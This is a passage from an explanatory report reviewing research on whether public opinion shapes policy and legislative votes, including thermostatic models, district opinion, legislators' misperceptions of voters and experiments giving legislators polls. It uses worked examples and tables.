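2. Take the ratio between two years in which pollsters asked the same question. If the liberal share on health spending rose from 50% to 55%, the ratio is 1.10. If the liberal share on education rose from 60% to 63%, it is 1.05.
3. Average the ratios. With equal weights the result here is 1.075, so a mood of 60 in the earlier year would become 64.5 in the later one.
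4. Give more weight to questions that tend to move with the others, and smooth the series to reduce sampling noise.

Because of the fourth step, mood measures what the questions have in common. If opinion on one issue moves differently from opinion on the others, the method gives that issue less weight.

*Dynamic Representation*, a 1995 paper by Stimson and colleagues, also scores how liberal policy was each year. For the House and Senate, it uses roll-call votes and the ratings that interest groups give members for those votes. For the presidency, its evidence includes the legal briefs that the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer at the Supreme Court, files in other parties' cases. For the Court, it uses the justices' decisions.

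They then separated replacement from anticipation. In simplified form, the model has two equations:

Policy this year = a + b × Mood last year + c × Party composition + e

Party composition = d + f × Mood before the election + u

The coefficient *b* measures anticipation, the change in policy when mood changes and the parties' shares of seats stay the same. The product *f* × *c* measures replacement, in which mood changes who holds office and the new officeholders make different policy. The total response is *b* + *f* × *c*.

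When policy could change without waiting for an election, it followed public mood by about a year. Most of the House's response came from members adjusting before they faced voters, while the Senate's came mainly from elections changing who held the seats. Both processes affected the presidency. The Supreme Court, whose justices serve for life and never face voters, responded less.

Electoral security and term length may explain the difference between the House and Senate. House incumbents rarely lose, so elections change the membership little, but they face voters every two years and have reason to keep adjusting their positions. Senators can ignore a passing shift in opinion for several years, and a larger share of them lose when they do face voters. If the same pattern holds for a single issue, a campaign could expect House members to adjust within a year or two but might wait several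 elections for the Senate to change.

These estimates are probably less precise than they look. The study has only a few dozen yearly observations, and they are far from independent because mood mostly moved in long swings, becoming more conservative from the 1960s to about 1980 and then more liberal. Anything else that rose and fell on a similar schedule would also be correlated with policy.

Roll-call scores also depend on what comes to a vote. When the public becomes more liberal, congressional leaders may bring up bills they would previously have left in committee, and policy then becomes more liberal without any member changing position. But leaders encouraged by a liberal mood may also bring up more ambitious bills and lose more of them, which would make the chamber look more conservative in that year's scores. So we can't infer from a yearly score how many members would switch to "yes"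 on a given bill.

### The thermostatic model

If the government gives the public more of what it asked for, the public should then ask for less. Christopher Wlezien turned this idea into the *thermostatic model* in 1995, and he and Stuart Soroka later tested it in three countries. In the model, people have a preferred level of policy, like a preferred room temperature, and they call for more when policy is below that level and less when it is above.

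The model also fits how pollsters ask questions. They rarely ask how many billions of dollars the government should spend on defense, since few people could answer. They do ask whether it is spending too little, too much or about the right amount. According to the model, the answer depends on the gap:

Demand for more policy = Preferred level − Actual level

The preferred level isn't directly observable, so researchers estimate two equations. One describes the public and the other the government:

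Demand for more = a − b × Actual policy + c × Other influences on preferences + e

Change in policy = d + g × Demand for more last year + h × Party in power + u

If *b* is positive, people notice what the government has done and adjust their demands, which Soroka and Wlezien call public responsiveness. If *g* is positive, the government acts on the public's demands, which they call policy representation. The second equation includes the party in power so that *g* measures the response to opinion apart from any effect of a change in the governing party.

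In an invented example, the government spends $100 billion a year on flood defenses, and the public wants exactly that. Then a disastrous flood raises the public's preferred level to $120 billion, where it stays. For every $1 billion that spending falls short of this level, the share of people saying the government spends "too little" minus the share saying "too much" rises by two percentage points. For every point of this net demand, legislators raise the next year's budget by $0.1 billion.

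| Year | Preferred spending | Actual spending | Net demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flood) | $120 billion | $100 billion | 40 points |
| 2 | $120 billion | $104 billion | 32 points |
| 3 | $120 billion | $107.2 billion | 25.6 points |

Net demand falls by more than 14 points between the first year and the third because people notice that they are getting some of what they want. They still want just as much flood protection as before, though a campaigner who looked only at the polls might think they were losing interest. If nothing else changes, the gap closes by a fifth each year, so about half of it remains in year 4.

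Now suppose that the public forgets the flood after a year and its preferred level returns to $100 billion. Spending still rises to $104 billion in year 2, because legislators are responding to the previous year's polls. The public now thinks this is too much, so net demand is −8 points and spending falls to $103.2 billion in year 3. A permanent shift in opinion would eventually have added the full $20 billion. In one experiment on consensus messages, about half of the effect was gone after a week, and a gain in support that faded that quickly might never affect a budget.

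Laws are usually harder to undo than budgets, so a short burst of public concern could have a lasting result if a bill passed at the right moment. But under the thermostatic model, a weak law may satisfy part of the public's demand and make a stronger one harder to pass. This effect depends on whether people notice the law and how they judge it. Journalists can report total spending as a single number, while a new reporting rule for companies may have no effect on demand because hardly anyone knows about it.

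### Where the thermostat works

In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien tested the model on government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. In all three countries, they found that the public adjusted its preferences as spending changed and that spending followed those preferences. The pattern was clearest in defense and large social programs, and weaker in areas that receive little public attention. Attention may explain the difference, since people have to notice a policy change to react to it, and politicians have more to fear from voters who are paying attention.

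Political institutions explained some of the differences between countries. In a federal system such as Canada or the United States, several levels of government spend money on the same things, which makes it harder for people to tell what each has done. The public's response to changes in spending should therefore be stronger in Britain, where the central government controls more of the spending. Institutions also affect how policy responds to opinion. A British or Canadian cabinet usually controls its parliament between elections, while an American president has to bargain with a separately elected Congress. Soroka and Wlezien argue that this makes American policy more reliably responsive to opinion between elections.

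They also looked for evidence that politicians had shaped public opinion to match their existing plans. If politicians were preparing the public for a decision, we might expect preferences to shift toward it shortly before it took effect, but there was little sign of this. After spending went up, the public also tended to want less of an increase, whereas people would have wanted more if the government had led opinion.

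This is good evidence against the idea that opinion simply follows policy on broad spending areas. It is weaker evidence about a single controversial bill, where a president or party leader can take a side and change many supporters' opinions within weeks. A foreign attack can also persuade voters and legislators at the same time that defense spending should rise. Because the budget takes longer to change than opinion does, it would then appear to respond to the polls.

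Pacheco (2013), in *The Thermostatic Model of Responsiveness in the American States*, found that the public responds thermostatically to state policy too. When a state spent more on education or welfare, its residents' support for further increases fell, even after she accounted for federal spending. But spending rose with a state's own public opinion only where the legislature was highly professional, which broadly means that its members have longer sessions, better pay and more staff. Elsewhere legislators followed national opinion. Pacheco suggests that professional legislatures are better able to find out what their residents want.

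Congress is more professional than any state legislature, so Pacheco's result is mildly encouraging for a campaign aimed at Washington. It is less encouraging for a campaign that hopes to win in a few states by changing opinion there, because legislators in many states might not notice a local gain unless national polls moved too.

### Eight decades of policy in the states

The states offer many more comparisons than the national government does, because each state has its own history of opinion and policy. Caughey and Warshaw estimated how liberal each state's public and policies were from 1936 to 2014, treating economic and social issues separately. A more liberal public in one year predicted a shift toward more liberal policy afterward, given where policy already stood. This held for both kinds of issue, especially social ones.

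The yearly response was small, and large shifts came from many small changes over a long period. A made-up version of their kind of model shows how slowly this can work. Suppose that a state's policy closes 5% of the remaining gap each year after the public changes its mind for good. The numbers would be:

| Years after the shift in opinion | Share of the eventual policy change that has happened |
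|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |

A researcher who checked after two years might reasonably conclude that opinion had almost no effect on policy, even though most of the change would happen within 30 years. The two-year figure is the relevant one for a campaign that wants a law within one Congress, unless its issue is unusual and moves faster than state policy as a whole.

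Individual laws can change all at once even when the average moves gradually. A state either has a minimum age for buying tobacco or it doesn't. Gradual movement in an index of many policies probably means that a few laws change each year and most don't. If so, a 5% yearly response is closer to each bill having a small chance of passing that year than to every bill making a little progress.

Changes in party control accounted for only a fraction of this response, which fits the national result for the House better than the one for the Senate. But sitting officials can adapt to opinion slowly, and the long delay in the states came mostly from governments that were adapting.

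Responsiveness increased over the period, possibly because of the rise of the career politician. Soroka and Wlezien mention the argument that politicians who want to stay in office for decades have become more reliably interested in keeping voters happy. MIT News reports that the response was also stronger outside the South. For much of the period, Southern states prevented most of their Black residents from voting, and the Democratic Party faced little competition there, so officials had less to fear from public opinion as a whole.

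Caughey and Warshaw found no sign that ballot initiatives or campaign finance rules made states more responsive, and Pacheco also found no advantage for states with initiatives. These results seem to conflict with Pacheco's finding about professional legislatures, but the studies measured different things. Pacheco looked at support for spending on two programs, which legislators may need staff to discover, while Caughey and Warshaw looked at general liberalism, which politicians can probably judge from election results and national news.

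### What this means for a single issue

An index of mood or general liberalism is a good way to test whether government follows the overall direction of public opinion, but it doesn't show how policy responds when opinion on one subject changes. If a campaign raised support for one regulation by ten points, and that question made up a hundredth of the index, mood would rise by about a tenth of a point. Based on the evidence on mood, we would then expect almost no effect on policy, even if legislators responded strongly to opinion on that issue.

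A bill that regulates an industry has a better chance when the public wants more government in general. If it passes, supporters could credit favorable polls, even though opinion on the bill itself might have had no effect. Public preferences in different areas tend to rise and fall together, but a public that wants less government overall may still want more of it on one issue. Studies of public mood provide little guidance on which of these preferences a legislator would follow.

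The spending studies come closer to describing a single issue, but defense and welfare are enormous policy areas with decades of polling. Page and Shapiro's study comes closer still because it examines particular policies. Its 43% match rate, or about one in five after subtracting the matches expected by chance, is probably a better starting point for one issue than the much smoother relationship between mood and policy. However, the study leaves out changes in opinion smaller than about six points.

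Polls on specific bills are also hard to interpret. Someone who says yes to a $12 minimum wage may prefer $10 or $15, and would say yes to several different bills. Many people give an answer because the interviewer expects one, particularly when "don't know" isn't an option. People are more likely to support spending increases when the question doesn't mention higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. A legislator who discounts a poll showing 70% support for an unfamiliar bill may therefore be reading the public correctly, even though a regression would count this as unresponsiveness.

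The sociologist Paul Burstein raised another difficulty in a 2006 article, *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High*. Researchers can study opinion only on issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters choose prominent ones, where legislators have the most reason to follow the public. Most of what Congress considers gets little attention and often no polling, so the published studies overstate how responsive government is overall.

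The bias could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-point rise in support raises the chance of passage by 0.6 points on prominent issues and 0.1 points on obscure ones. If 90% of the issues in published studies are prominent, the average estimate is 0.55 points. If only 10% of the bills before Congress are prominent, the true average is 0.15 points, less than a third as large.

Other biases work in the opposite direction, making government look less responsive than it is. Pollsters tend to ask about proposals still in dispute, and rarely about policies that the government adopted long ago because nearly everyone wanted them. Errors in measuring opinion also flatten the slope of a regression of policy on opinion, because some of the apparent differences in opinion are noise, which policy can't respond to. Burstein's argument is still persuasive for obscure issues, because voters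 who have never heard of a bill can't reward or punish legislators for how they voted on it.

His argument lowers expectations for a consensus campaign less if the campaign makes the issue more prominent. In that case, the estimates from prominent issues apply, and even a modest gain in support may affect policy more than it did before. But people have limited attention, so an issue can matter more to their vote only if others matter less. The experiments on consensus messages measured support and worry, but not how much the issue affected people's choice of candidate.

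## How a district's opinion reaches its representative's vote

Testing whether members of Congress vote differently because their constituents want different things requires measuring opinion in each district, rather than only nationally, and comparing it with the votes of its representative. Miller and Stokes (1963) did this in *Constituency Influence in Congress*, and much of the later research tries to answer their questions with better data.

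### The 1958 interviews

Right after the 1958 election, a team led by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes interviewed House members from 116 districts, their opponents, and a sample of constituents. The team scored everyone on three subjects: social welfare, American involvement abroad, and federal action to protect the civil rights of Black Americans. They averaged the constituents' scores in each district and correlated the averages with the members' roll-call votes. They also asked the members, in confidence, for their own opinions and for what they thought their districts wanted.

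The table gives the results as correlations, which are 1 when two measures line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Subject | District opinion and the member's votes | District opinion and the member's own views | District opinion and the member's guess at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | about 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Foreign involvement | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Civil rights | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

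Miller and Stokes describe two paths of influence that resemble replacement and anticipation. One runs through the member's own views and the other through his perception of what the district wants. On social welfare, the first path explained twice as much of the voting as the second. On civil rights, the perception path accounted for about 69% of what district opinion explained, even under the assumption least favorable to it. Cnudde and McCrone (1966), in *The Linkage between Constituency Attitudes and Congressional Voting Behavior*, also concluded from a reanalysis that the member's perception was the main path. On foreign affairs, district opinion was not linked to votes, and a number of members followed the administration.

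A campaign to change sitting members' votes depends on the perception path, in which members vote according to what they believe their districts want. In 1958 members perceived their districts' opinions fairly accurately on only one of the three subjects studied, and researchers have since tested in experiments whether better information changes how legislators vote.

The study's weak point is its small sample of fewer than 2,000 constituents across 116 districts, or about 17 per district. On a yes-or-no question, 17 interviews give a margin of error of roughly 24 percentage points. To check their samples, Miller and Stokes estimated each district's Democratic vote share from the interviews, compared it with the official returns, and found a correlation of 0.93. But they warned that the correlation was high because districts differ so much in their party vote, and that sampling error distorts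 results more on subjects where districts differ less.

A standard formula shows how much more:

Observed correlation = True correlation × √(V ÷ (V + S))

*V* is the variance of true opinion across districts, and *S* is the variance that comes from interviewing so few people in each. If support for foreign aid has a standard deviation of 6 points across districts, *V* is 36. With 17 interviews per district, *S* is about 147. The square root of *V*/(*V* + *S*) is then 0.44, so a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.27. Northern and Southern districts disagreed sharply about civil rights in the 1950s, so *V* was probably much larger for that subject and the correlation less reduced. Some of the contrast between the three subjects may therefore come from the small samples rather than from how members behaved.

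Ansolabehere and Jones note that later critics accused the study of "massive measurement error". A 1978 election survey measured district opinion better by sampling people by congressional district. *Constituency, Party, and Representation in Congress* (Page, Shapiro and colleagues, 1984) used that survey and found that members represented district opinion well on social welfare and women's issues, nearly as well on racial issues, and much less well on abortion or law and order. The 1958 figure for social welfare was probably too low.

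### Estimating opinion in every district

A national poll of 1,500 people reaches three or four in each of the 435 House districts. Researchers now usually get around this with *multilevel regression and poststratification*, or MRP, which assumes that similar people in similar places have similar opinions. It works like this:

1. Combine many national polls that asked the same question. Fit a regression that predicts each respondent's answer from characteristics such as age, sex, race and education, and from where the person lives.
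2. Estimate how far each district leans away from what its residents' characteristics would predict. If a district has few respondents, the model pulls its estimate toward the level typical of districts with, for example, similar incomes and past presidential votes.
3. Look up in the census how many people of each type live in the district, and average the predictions in those proportions.

In an invented example, the model predicts that 70% of college graduates in a district support a bill, and 50% of other adults do. If graduates are a quarter of the district's adults, its estimated support is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 50, or 55%. Real models divide people into many more groups.

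MRP estimates a district's opinion much better than 17 interviews do, but it detects local change poorly. If a campaign raised support by two points in one district and nowhere else, the estimate would show little of the gain, because the model reduces sampling noise by pulling each district's estimate toward those of similar districts. When past presidential vote is one of the predictors, the estimates will also follow party lines to some degree, whether or not real opinion does.

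### Responsive legislatures that still defy majorities

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips applied MRP to 39 state policies in a 2012 article, *The Democratic Deficit in the States*. A state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents wanted it, even after accounting for other influences. Yet policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, no better than chance.

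As with the minimum wage, these findings are compatible, because states can respond to opinion and still stop short of what most people want. Lax and Phillips also found that policy overreacted to party and ideology, so laws differed more from state to state than residents' preferences did.

*"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka 2025) examines the same problem for individual legislators, using referendum results instead of polls. It covers 4,192 roll-call votes that state legislators cast on 33 laws in ten states. Opponents later forced each law onto the ballot, so voters in every district voted on the same text as their legislator. The laws covered subjects ranging from same-sex marriage to hunting wolves from airplanes.

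Across all the votes, each additional percentage point of district support for a law was associated with a 1.08-point higher probability that the legislator voted yes. A legislator whose district was 60% in favor was therefore about 11 points more likely to vote for the law than one whose district split evenly. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time.

Matsusaka then calculated the slope and the share of matching votes separately for each chamber and law, which gave him 66 pairs of numbers. If steep slopes went with matching votes, the pairs would show it, but the slope explained only 0.6% of the variation in matching. These were some of the extremes:

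| Chamber and subject of the law | Slope | Votes matching the district majority |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate, 2003, employer health coverage | 3.93 | 100% |
| California Senate, 1999, lawsuits against insurers (second law) | 4.71 | 38.9% |
| North Dakota Senate, 2015, corporate dairy and swine farms | 6.71 | 35.6% |
| California Senate, 1998, a tribe's video lottery terminals | −5.88 | 75% |

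Ranking the laws by slope alone would also reverse their order by how often legislators matched their districts. Legislators did so on 79.6% of votes on laws that voters later kept and 48.8% on laws that voters repealed, but the slope was steeper for the repealed laws.

So a steep slope doesn't show that majorities get their way, and with a range from −5.88 to 6.71, the average of 1.08 is an unreliable guide to any one bill. The sample is also unusual because it includes only laws that a legislature passed and opponents thought worth attacking, which excludes popular bills that died in committee.

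### How much of the slope is party

The slope of 1.08 comes from comparing votes on different laws as well as votes by different members. Matsusaka also compared legislators who voted on the same law in the same chamber, and the slope was between 2.5 and 3.2 for most of the groups he examined. When he looked at each party separately, it dropped to 1.06 for Democrats and 1.09 for Republicans, so well over half of the steeper slope comes from a difference between the parties. Districts that like a law tend to have representatives from the party that wrote it, and those representatives would mostly have voted for it anyway.

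In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2024), a study of nearly the same votes, Matsusaka separates district opinion from the legislator's own ideology, which he measures from past roll calls. Legislators voted with their district 93% of the time when its opinion matched their ideology, and 28% of the time when the two conflicted. They mostly followed their ideology even in districts where more than 70% of voters were on the other side.

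Opinion did affect votes. The table shows the estimated chance of a yes vote. "Opposed" and "in favor" describe a legislator about as partisan as the average member of either party.

| Support in the district | Legislator opposed by ideology | Legislator in the middle | Legislator in favor by ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% | 87% |
| 60% | 50% | 73% | 95% |

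As support in a district rose from 40% to 60%, an opponent's chance of voting yes rose by about 30 percentage points, or 1.5 points for each point of support. A natural supporter's chance rose by only about 0.8 points for each point of support, because it was already higher. But replacing an opponent with a supporter in an evenly divided district would have raised the chance of a yes vote by 51 points.

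Legislators mostly went against their district's majority when voters left their usual side on an issue, as when a Republican district supports a higher minimum wage. The cause was not usually that voters had elected someone with the wrong ideology. The legislator's ideology matched the district's vote for president in about 88% of cases, and this was just as true when the legislator went against the majority. This is discouraging for an issue that appeals across party lines, because representatives are least likely to follow the voters whom a campaign wins over in the other party's districts.

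### Salience

Researchers can allow for the effect of salience by letting the slope vary with it:

Chance of a yes vote = a + (b + d × Salience) × Support + e

Suppose salience runs from 0 for an obscure bill to 1 for front-page news, *b* is 0.2, and *d* is 0.8. A five-point gain in support would then raise the chance of a yes vote by one point on the obscure bill and by five points on the front-page bill.

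In a 2009 study of state policies on gay rights, Lax and Phillips found that policy followed opinion much more closely on the issues that got more attention. The strong link on civil rights in the 1958 interviews fits this pattern.

Matsusaka's evidence is mixed. He measured attention by whether the state's leading newspaper covered a law on its front page, on an inside page or not at all. Legislators were 17 points more likely to match their district on front-page laws than on laws the newspaper did not cover, and 10 points more likely on inside-page laws. When he compared each legislator's votes only with that legislator's other votes, the differences fell to 5 points and −1 point, neither statistically significant. These figures also measure how often votes match district opinion, which his own work shows is different from the slope.

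The effect of salience is hard to isolate because issues usually become prominent when parties, donors and organized groups are fighting over them, and each of these can influence a legislator's vote directly. Even so, AI's rank among voters' concerns is a reasonable clue to how much votes on an AI bill would vary with district opinion.

### How often voters punish a vote

In *Out of Step, Out of Office* (2002), Brandice Canes-Wrone, David Brady and John Cogan found that House incumbents from 1956 to 1996 who voted with the extreme of their party instead of its middle lost 1 to 3 percentage points of the vote. Wilkins extended their analysis to later elections and found that the penalty had shrunk to nearly zero in the most recent decade. As voters have become more loyal to their parties, fewer of them may be willing to switch sides because of a member's record.

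Those estimates are for a member's whole voting record. LegBranch's *Do roll call votes influence member reelection prospects?* reports that single votes made little difference to whether people voted for their incumbent, even the vote on repealing "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the ban on openly gay people serving in the military. The exception was the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which became more famous than almost any other bill. Opponents of the law whose representative had voted for it were about 10 percentage points less likely to vote to re-elect that person.

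One possible explanation is that voters know little about their representatives. In 1958, fewer than one in five constituents in contested districts had read or heard anything about both candidates, and fewer than 2% of voters' comments about candidates concerned the three subjects in the study. More recent evidence suggests that voters are better informed. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, in *Congressional Representation*, asked people about 44 House votes between 2006 and 2018. On the average bill, 43% correctly said how their representative had voted and 19% got it wrong, while most of the others weren't sure.

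They also found that voters act on this. Someone who agreed with all of a representative's key votes was about 10 points more likely to vote for that representative than someone of the same party and ideology who agreed with half of them. By the same estimate, agreeing with all the votes instead of none makes a difference of about 20 points. Incumbents still lose little by voting against their district's majority, because they gain support from the minority. Suppose that a district splits 60–40 on every bill, and its representative switches from always voting with the minority to always voting with the majority. She gains 20 points among 60% of voters and loses 20 points among the other 40%, so her overall vote share rises by 12 points minus 8, or 4 points. If there were ten such bills, reversing her vote on one would gain her 0.4 points.

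The actual shift in a typical district is about 2 points, according to a summary of *Congressional Representation* (2021) on the journal's website. A loss that size defeats only incumbents who would otherwise have won with less than about 52% of the vote.

More than four-fifths of the incumbents in Congress who faced opponents in 1958 said that their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result. Miller and Stokes thought this belief was partly an illusion, because the people who write to a member or come to meetings know far more about politics than the average voter. But they also thought it was partly sound, because an incumbent already has a bloc of loyal party voters, and small gains and losses beyond that bloc decide whether he is reelected. Many voters also hear about a vote secondhand, from a local party, a newspaper or an interest group, and may remember only that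 they dislike him. Brooks Hays of Arkansas lost to a write-in candidate in 1958 because voters thought him too moderate on civil rights, and a few defeats like his were enough to make other members careful.

Matsusaka, however, found almost no sign that legislators with more reason to fear defeat stay closer to their districts, as they should if that fear is what keeps legislators in line. Legislators from competitive districts were no more likely to match their constituents than those from safe seats, and being in a final term under term limits made no significant difference. Legislators in safe seats may stay safe by being careful, so that everyone feels some of the same pressure. Larry Bartels raised this possibility in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, a 1991 study of Congress and the Reagan defense buildup, suggesting that incumbents might respond to large changes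 in opinion even when they are in little danger of losing. Comparing safe and competitive seats can't confirm this explanation, because it predicts no difference between them.

### Whether opinion moves the vote

All of these slopes compare different districts, so they may overstate how far one representative would move if opinion in her own district changed.

One reason is that voters choose like-minded people. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler tested this in 2004 by comparing districts that a Democrat had barely won with those a Democrat had barely lost. Voters in the two groups had almost the same opinions, but their representatives voted very differently, along party lines. They concluded that voters choose between the parties' positions and do little to pull either toward the center. Ryan (2022) likewise describes research suggesting that members of Congress don't adjust as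 their district's preferences shift, so that voters "elect, rather than affect" policy.

Other evidence suggests that sitting members do adjust somewhat. Amihai Glazer and Marc Robbins found in 1985 that House members changed how they voted when redistricting gave them different voters. Matsusaka reports that most studies of whether incumbents follow changes in their constituents' opinion find some support for it, but also that a legislator's overall record changes little when the constituency does. The national studies by Stimson and colleagues found that most of the House's response to mood came from sitting members, which could be consistent with these findings if many members each move a little. A small shift by 200 members would be visible in a national average but still look tiny beside the gap between the parties.

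The other reason is that voters may be following the politicians. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see what happened when an issue became prominent in a campaign. If voters judged candidates on the issue, those who disagreed with their preferred candidate should have switched to another one. Mostly they kept the candidate and changed their opinion on the issue.

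When voters follow their party leaders, the slope between district opinion and votes can be steep even if opinion has no influence on representatives. Suppose that nobody has a view on a new bill until Democratic leaders endorse it and Republican leaders oppose it. In each party, 80% of voters then adopt their leaders' position and 20% take the other side. Support for the bill will be 59% in a district that is 65% Democratic and 35% Republican, and 41% in a district with the reverse split. If each representative belongs to the district's majority party and votes the party line, an 18-point difference in support goes with a 100-point difference in the chance of a yes vote. The slope is 5.6, close to the steepest in Matsusaka's data.

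In 2017, David Broockman and Daniel Butler tested whether individual politicians can change their constituents' opinions. State legislators agreed to send their constituents letters with randomly assigned content. People who learned that their legislator disagreed with them on an issue often moved toward the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification, and they didn't think less of the legislator for disagreeing. If that is typical, a representative who decides to vote against a popular bill can make it less popular at home by saying so.

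Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki accept that voters sometimes assume politicians they like agree with them. To remove this bias, they estimate the effect of perceived agreement using only the variation in it that the representative's actual vote predicts. They also control for party and ideology, and they run experiments that tell randomly chosen people how their representative voted. Voters reward agreement in all of these analyses. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki also note that field experiments like Broockman and Butler's change what constituents know about a legislator's position without changing the position itself.

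The House had voted on almost all of the bills before the survey asked people for their opinions. Some respondents who agreed with their representative may have adopted her view because they already trusted her, which would inflate the estimated reward for agreeing with voters. Using the actual vote as a predictor corrects for people who misremember how she voted, but not for people she has persuaded. To separate persuasion from prior agreement, researchers would have to measure people's opinions before their representative took a side.

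## What legislators know about public opinion, and whether telling them changes votes

Sitting members can adjust only to opinion they know about. Legislators can look up national polls on almost anything, but few polls cover a single district. Legislators' estimates of local opinion are often wrong by far more than any shift a consensus campaign could produce.

### How far off state politicians' estimates are

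The largest American study, *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018), collected 3,765 surveys from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. Each survey asked what percentage of people in the politician's district would agree with a given policy. Broockman and Skovron compared these guesses with the answers people in those districts gave to nearly identical questions in a national survey of 56,200 Americans. The table shows the 2014 averages, rounded to whole numbers.

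| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average guess | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Police may question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% | +12 |
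| Employers may refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% | +4 |

In every row, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than they were. Uncertainty could explain some of this, because people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle of the scale, and so underestimate something that 84% of people want, whatever its politics. But uncertainty alone wouldn't put the average guess on the wrong side of 50%, as happened on abortion and assault rifles, or further from 50% than the true figure, as happened on legal status for immigrants.

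The survey answers may also overstate how many people would back a policy after a campaign against it. In November 2016, Nevada voters narrowly approved background checks for private gun sales and Maine voters narrowly rejected them, although polls found overwhelming support. A politician who guessed that 48% of voters supported background checks would have been far below the survey results but close to the vote share in both states.

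Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. They underestimated support for same-sex marriage by 15 points, compared with 2 for Democrats, and support for background checks by 42 points, compared with 32. In the few districts where both candidates replied, the Republican usually saw a more conservative public than the Democrat did, so at least one of them was wrong. Incumbents and candidates in closely contested districts made errors about as large as other candidates did. Politicians who had commissioned more polls weren't significantly more accurate, and most had commissioned none.

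Legislators' perceptions, like their votes, can follow public support closely and still be biased. Broockman and Skovron found that politicians' estimates were heavily biased but still rose strongly with actual support, since politicians from more liberal districts knew that their districts were more liberal. A legislator whose bias is constant can still react to change. One who guesses 40% when support is 50%, and 45% when it is 55%, is ten points too low both times but has noticed the whole five-point gain.

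That slope comes from comparing districts, however, and a politician can learn from past election results alone that one district is more liberal than another. Nobody asked these politicians whether opinion in their own district had changed since the previous year, which they would have to notice for a consensus campaign to work.

### What congressional staff think voters want

Members of Congress rely heavily on their staff to find out what voters want. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the aides who usually advise a member on how to vote. The survey covered five issues that Congress had recently considered and received 101 replies, a response rate of 9.6%.

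Of the aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides seemed to assume that voters agreed with them. On each issue, the errors of aides who favored the policy differed from those of aides who opposed it by 17 to 36 points. Neither long experience in Congress nor working for a member in a close race made aides more accurate.

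The relationship between aides' guesses and actual district opinion was much weaker than among state politicians. Within each party, aides from districts with more support for a policy mostly didn't guess higher, and the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the ten combinations of party and issue. This may partly reflect the small sample, because actual opinion varies little between districts on these issues (support for background checks ran from 73% to 95%) and about 50 people per party are too few to detect a modest relationship. If the weak relationship is real, it is a bigger problem for a campaign than the bias, because a representative's office may not notice at all when opinion in the district changes.

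Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. That is only a correlation, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also ran two experiments in the survey. In the first, aides imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of their constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each group of aides had between 17 and 36 people. With 25 in each, the 28-point gap between employees and ordinary constituents would have a margin of error of about 27 points.

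The second experiment used a list to get honest answers to an awkward question. Half the aides saw four kinds of people and reported *how many* of them, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, so an estimated 45% of aides had changed their thinking after talking to a contributor. The confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 100%, and the result doesn't show that the money persuaded them.

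Follow-up interviews with 18 aides explain more about how public opinion reaches an office. Aides generally log every call, letter and email in a database, and can count how many ask the member to vote for or against a bill. These counts often go into the recommendation on how to vote, and they influence which issues the office works on. So an office can notice a few hundred people who contact it but miss a much larger shift in opinion among people who don't.

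### Whether the conservative tilt has lasted

All of the American surveys above date from Barack Obama's presidency, when conservatives were unusually active in opposition. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were misled by who contacted them. In a 2008 survey, 43% of Republicans in Republican-held US House districts had contacted their representative, compared with 30% of Democrats there. Republicans made up half of the people in these districts but 62% of those who had contacted their representative. In Democratic-held districts, the gap was only three points.

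If this explanation is right, the tilt should vary with political activity. The limited data from 1958, 1992 and 2000 don't show the same tilt, and surveys from 1980 to 1992 don't show the same gap in contact. Broockman and Skovron note that the errors could shrink or reverse, for instance in response to protests against Donald Trump.

But Jean-Benoit Pilet, Lior Sheffer and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that most of them also thought the public was more conservative than it was. This makes purely American explanations, such as the Tea Party, less convincing. The study doesn't show whether American legislators still overestimate how conservative the public is.

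Newer American research on people who work in politics without holding office found a different pattern. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the researchers said that these people mostly believe the public shares their views, and that this tendency was no stronger among those who relied on partisan news sources. Psychologists call this the *false consensus effect*, and it would skew a group's estimates toward its own opinions, whether left or right. On an issue without settled left and right positions, a legislator's own view probably predicts the direction of the error better than a general conservative tilt does.

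### Giving legislators a poll before they vote

If legislators want to follow their voters but misjudge their opinions, accurate information should change some votes. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in the summer of 2008, when the governor called a special legislative session on a set of spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

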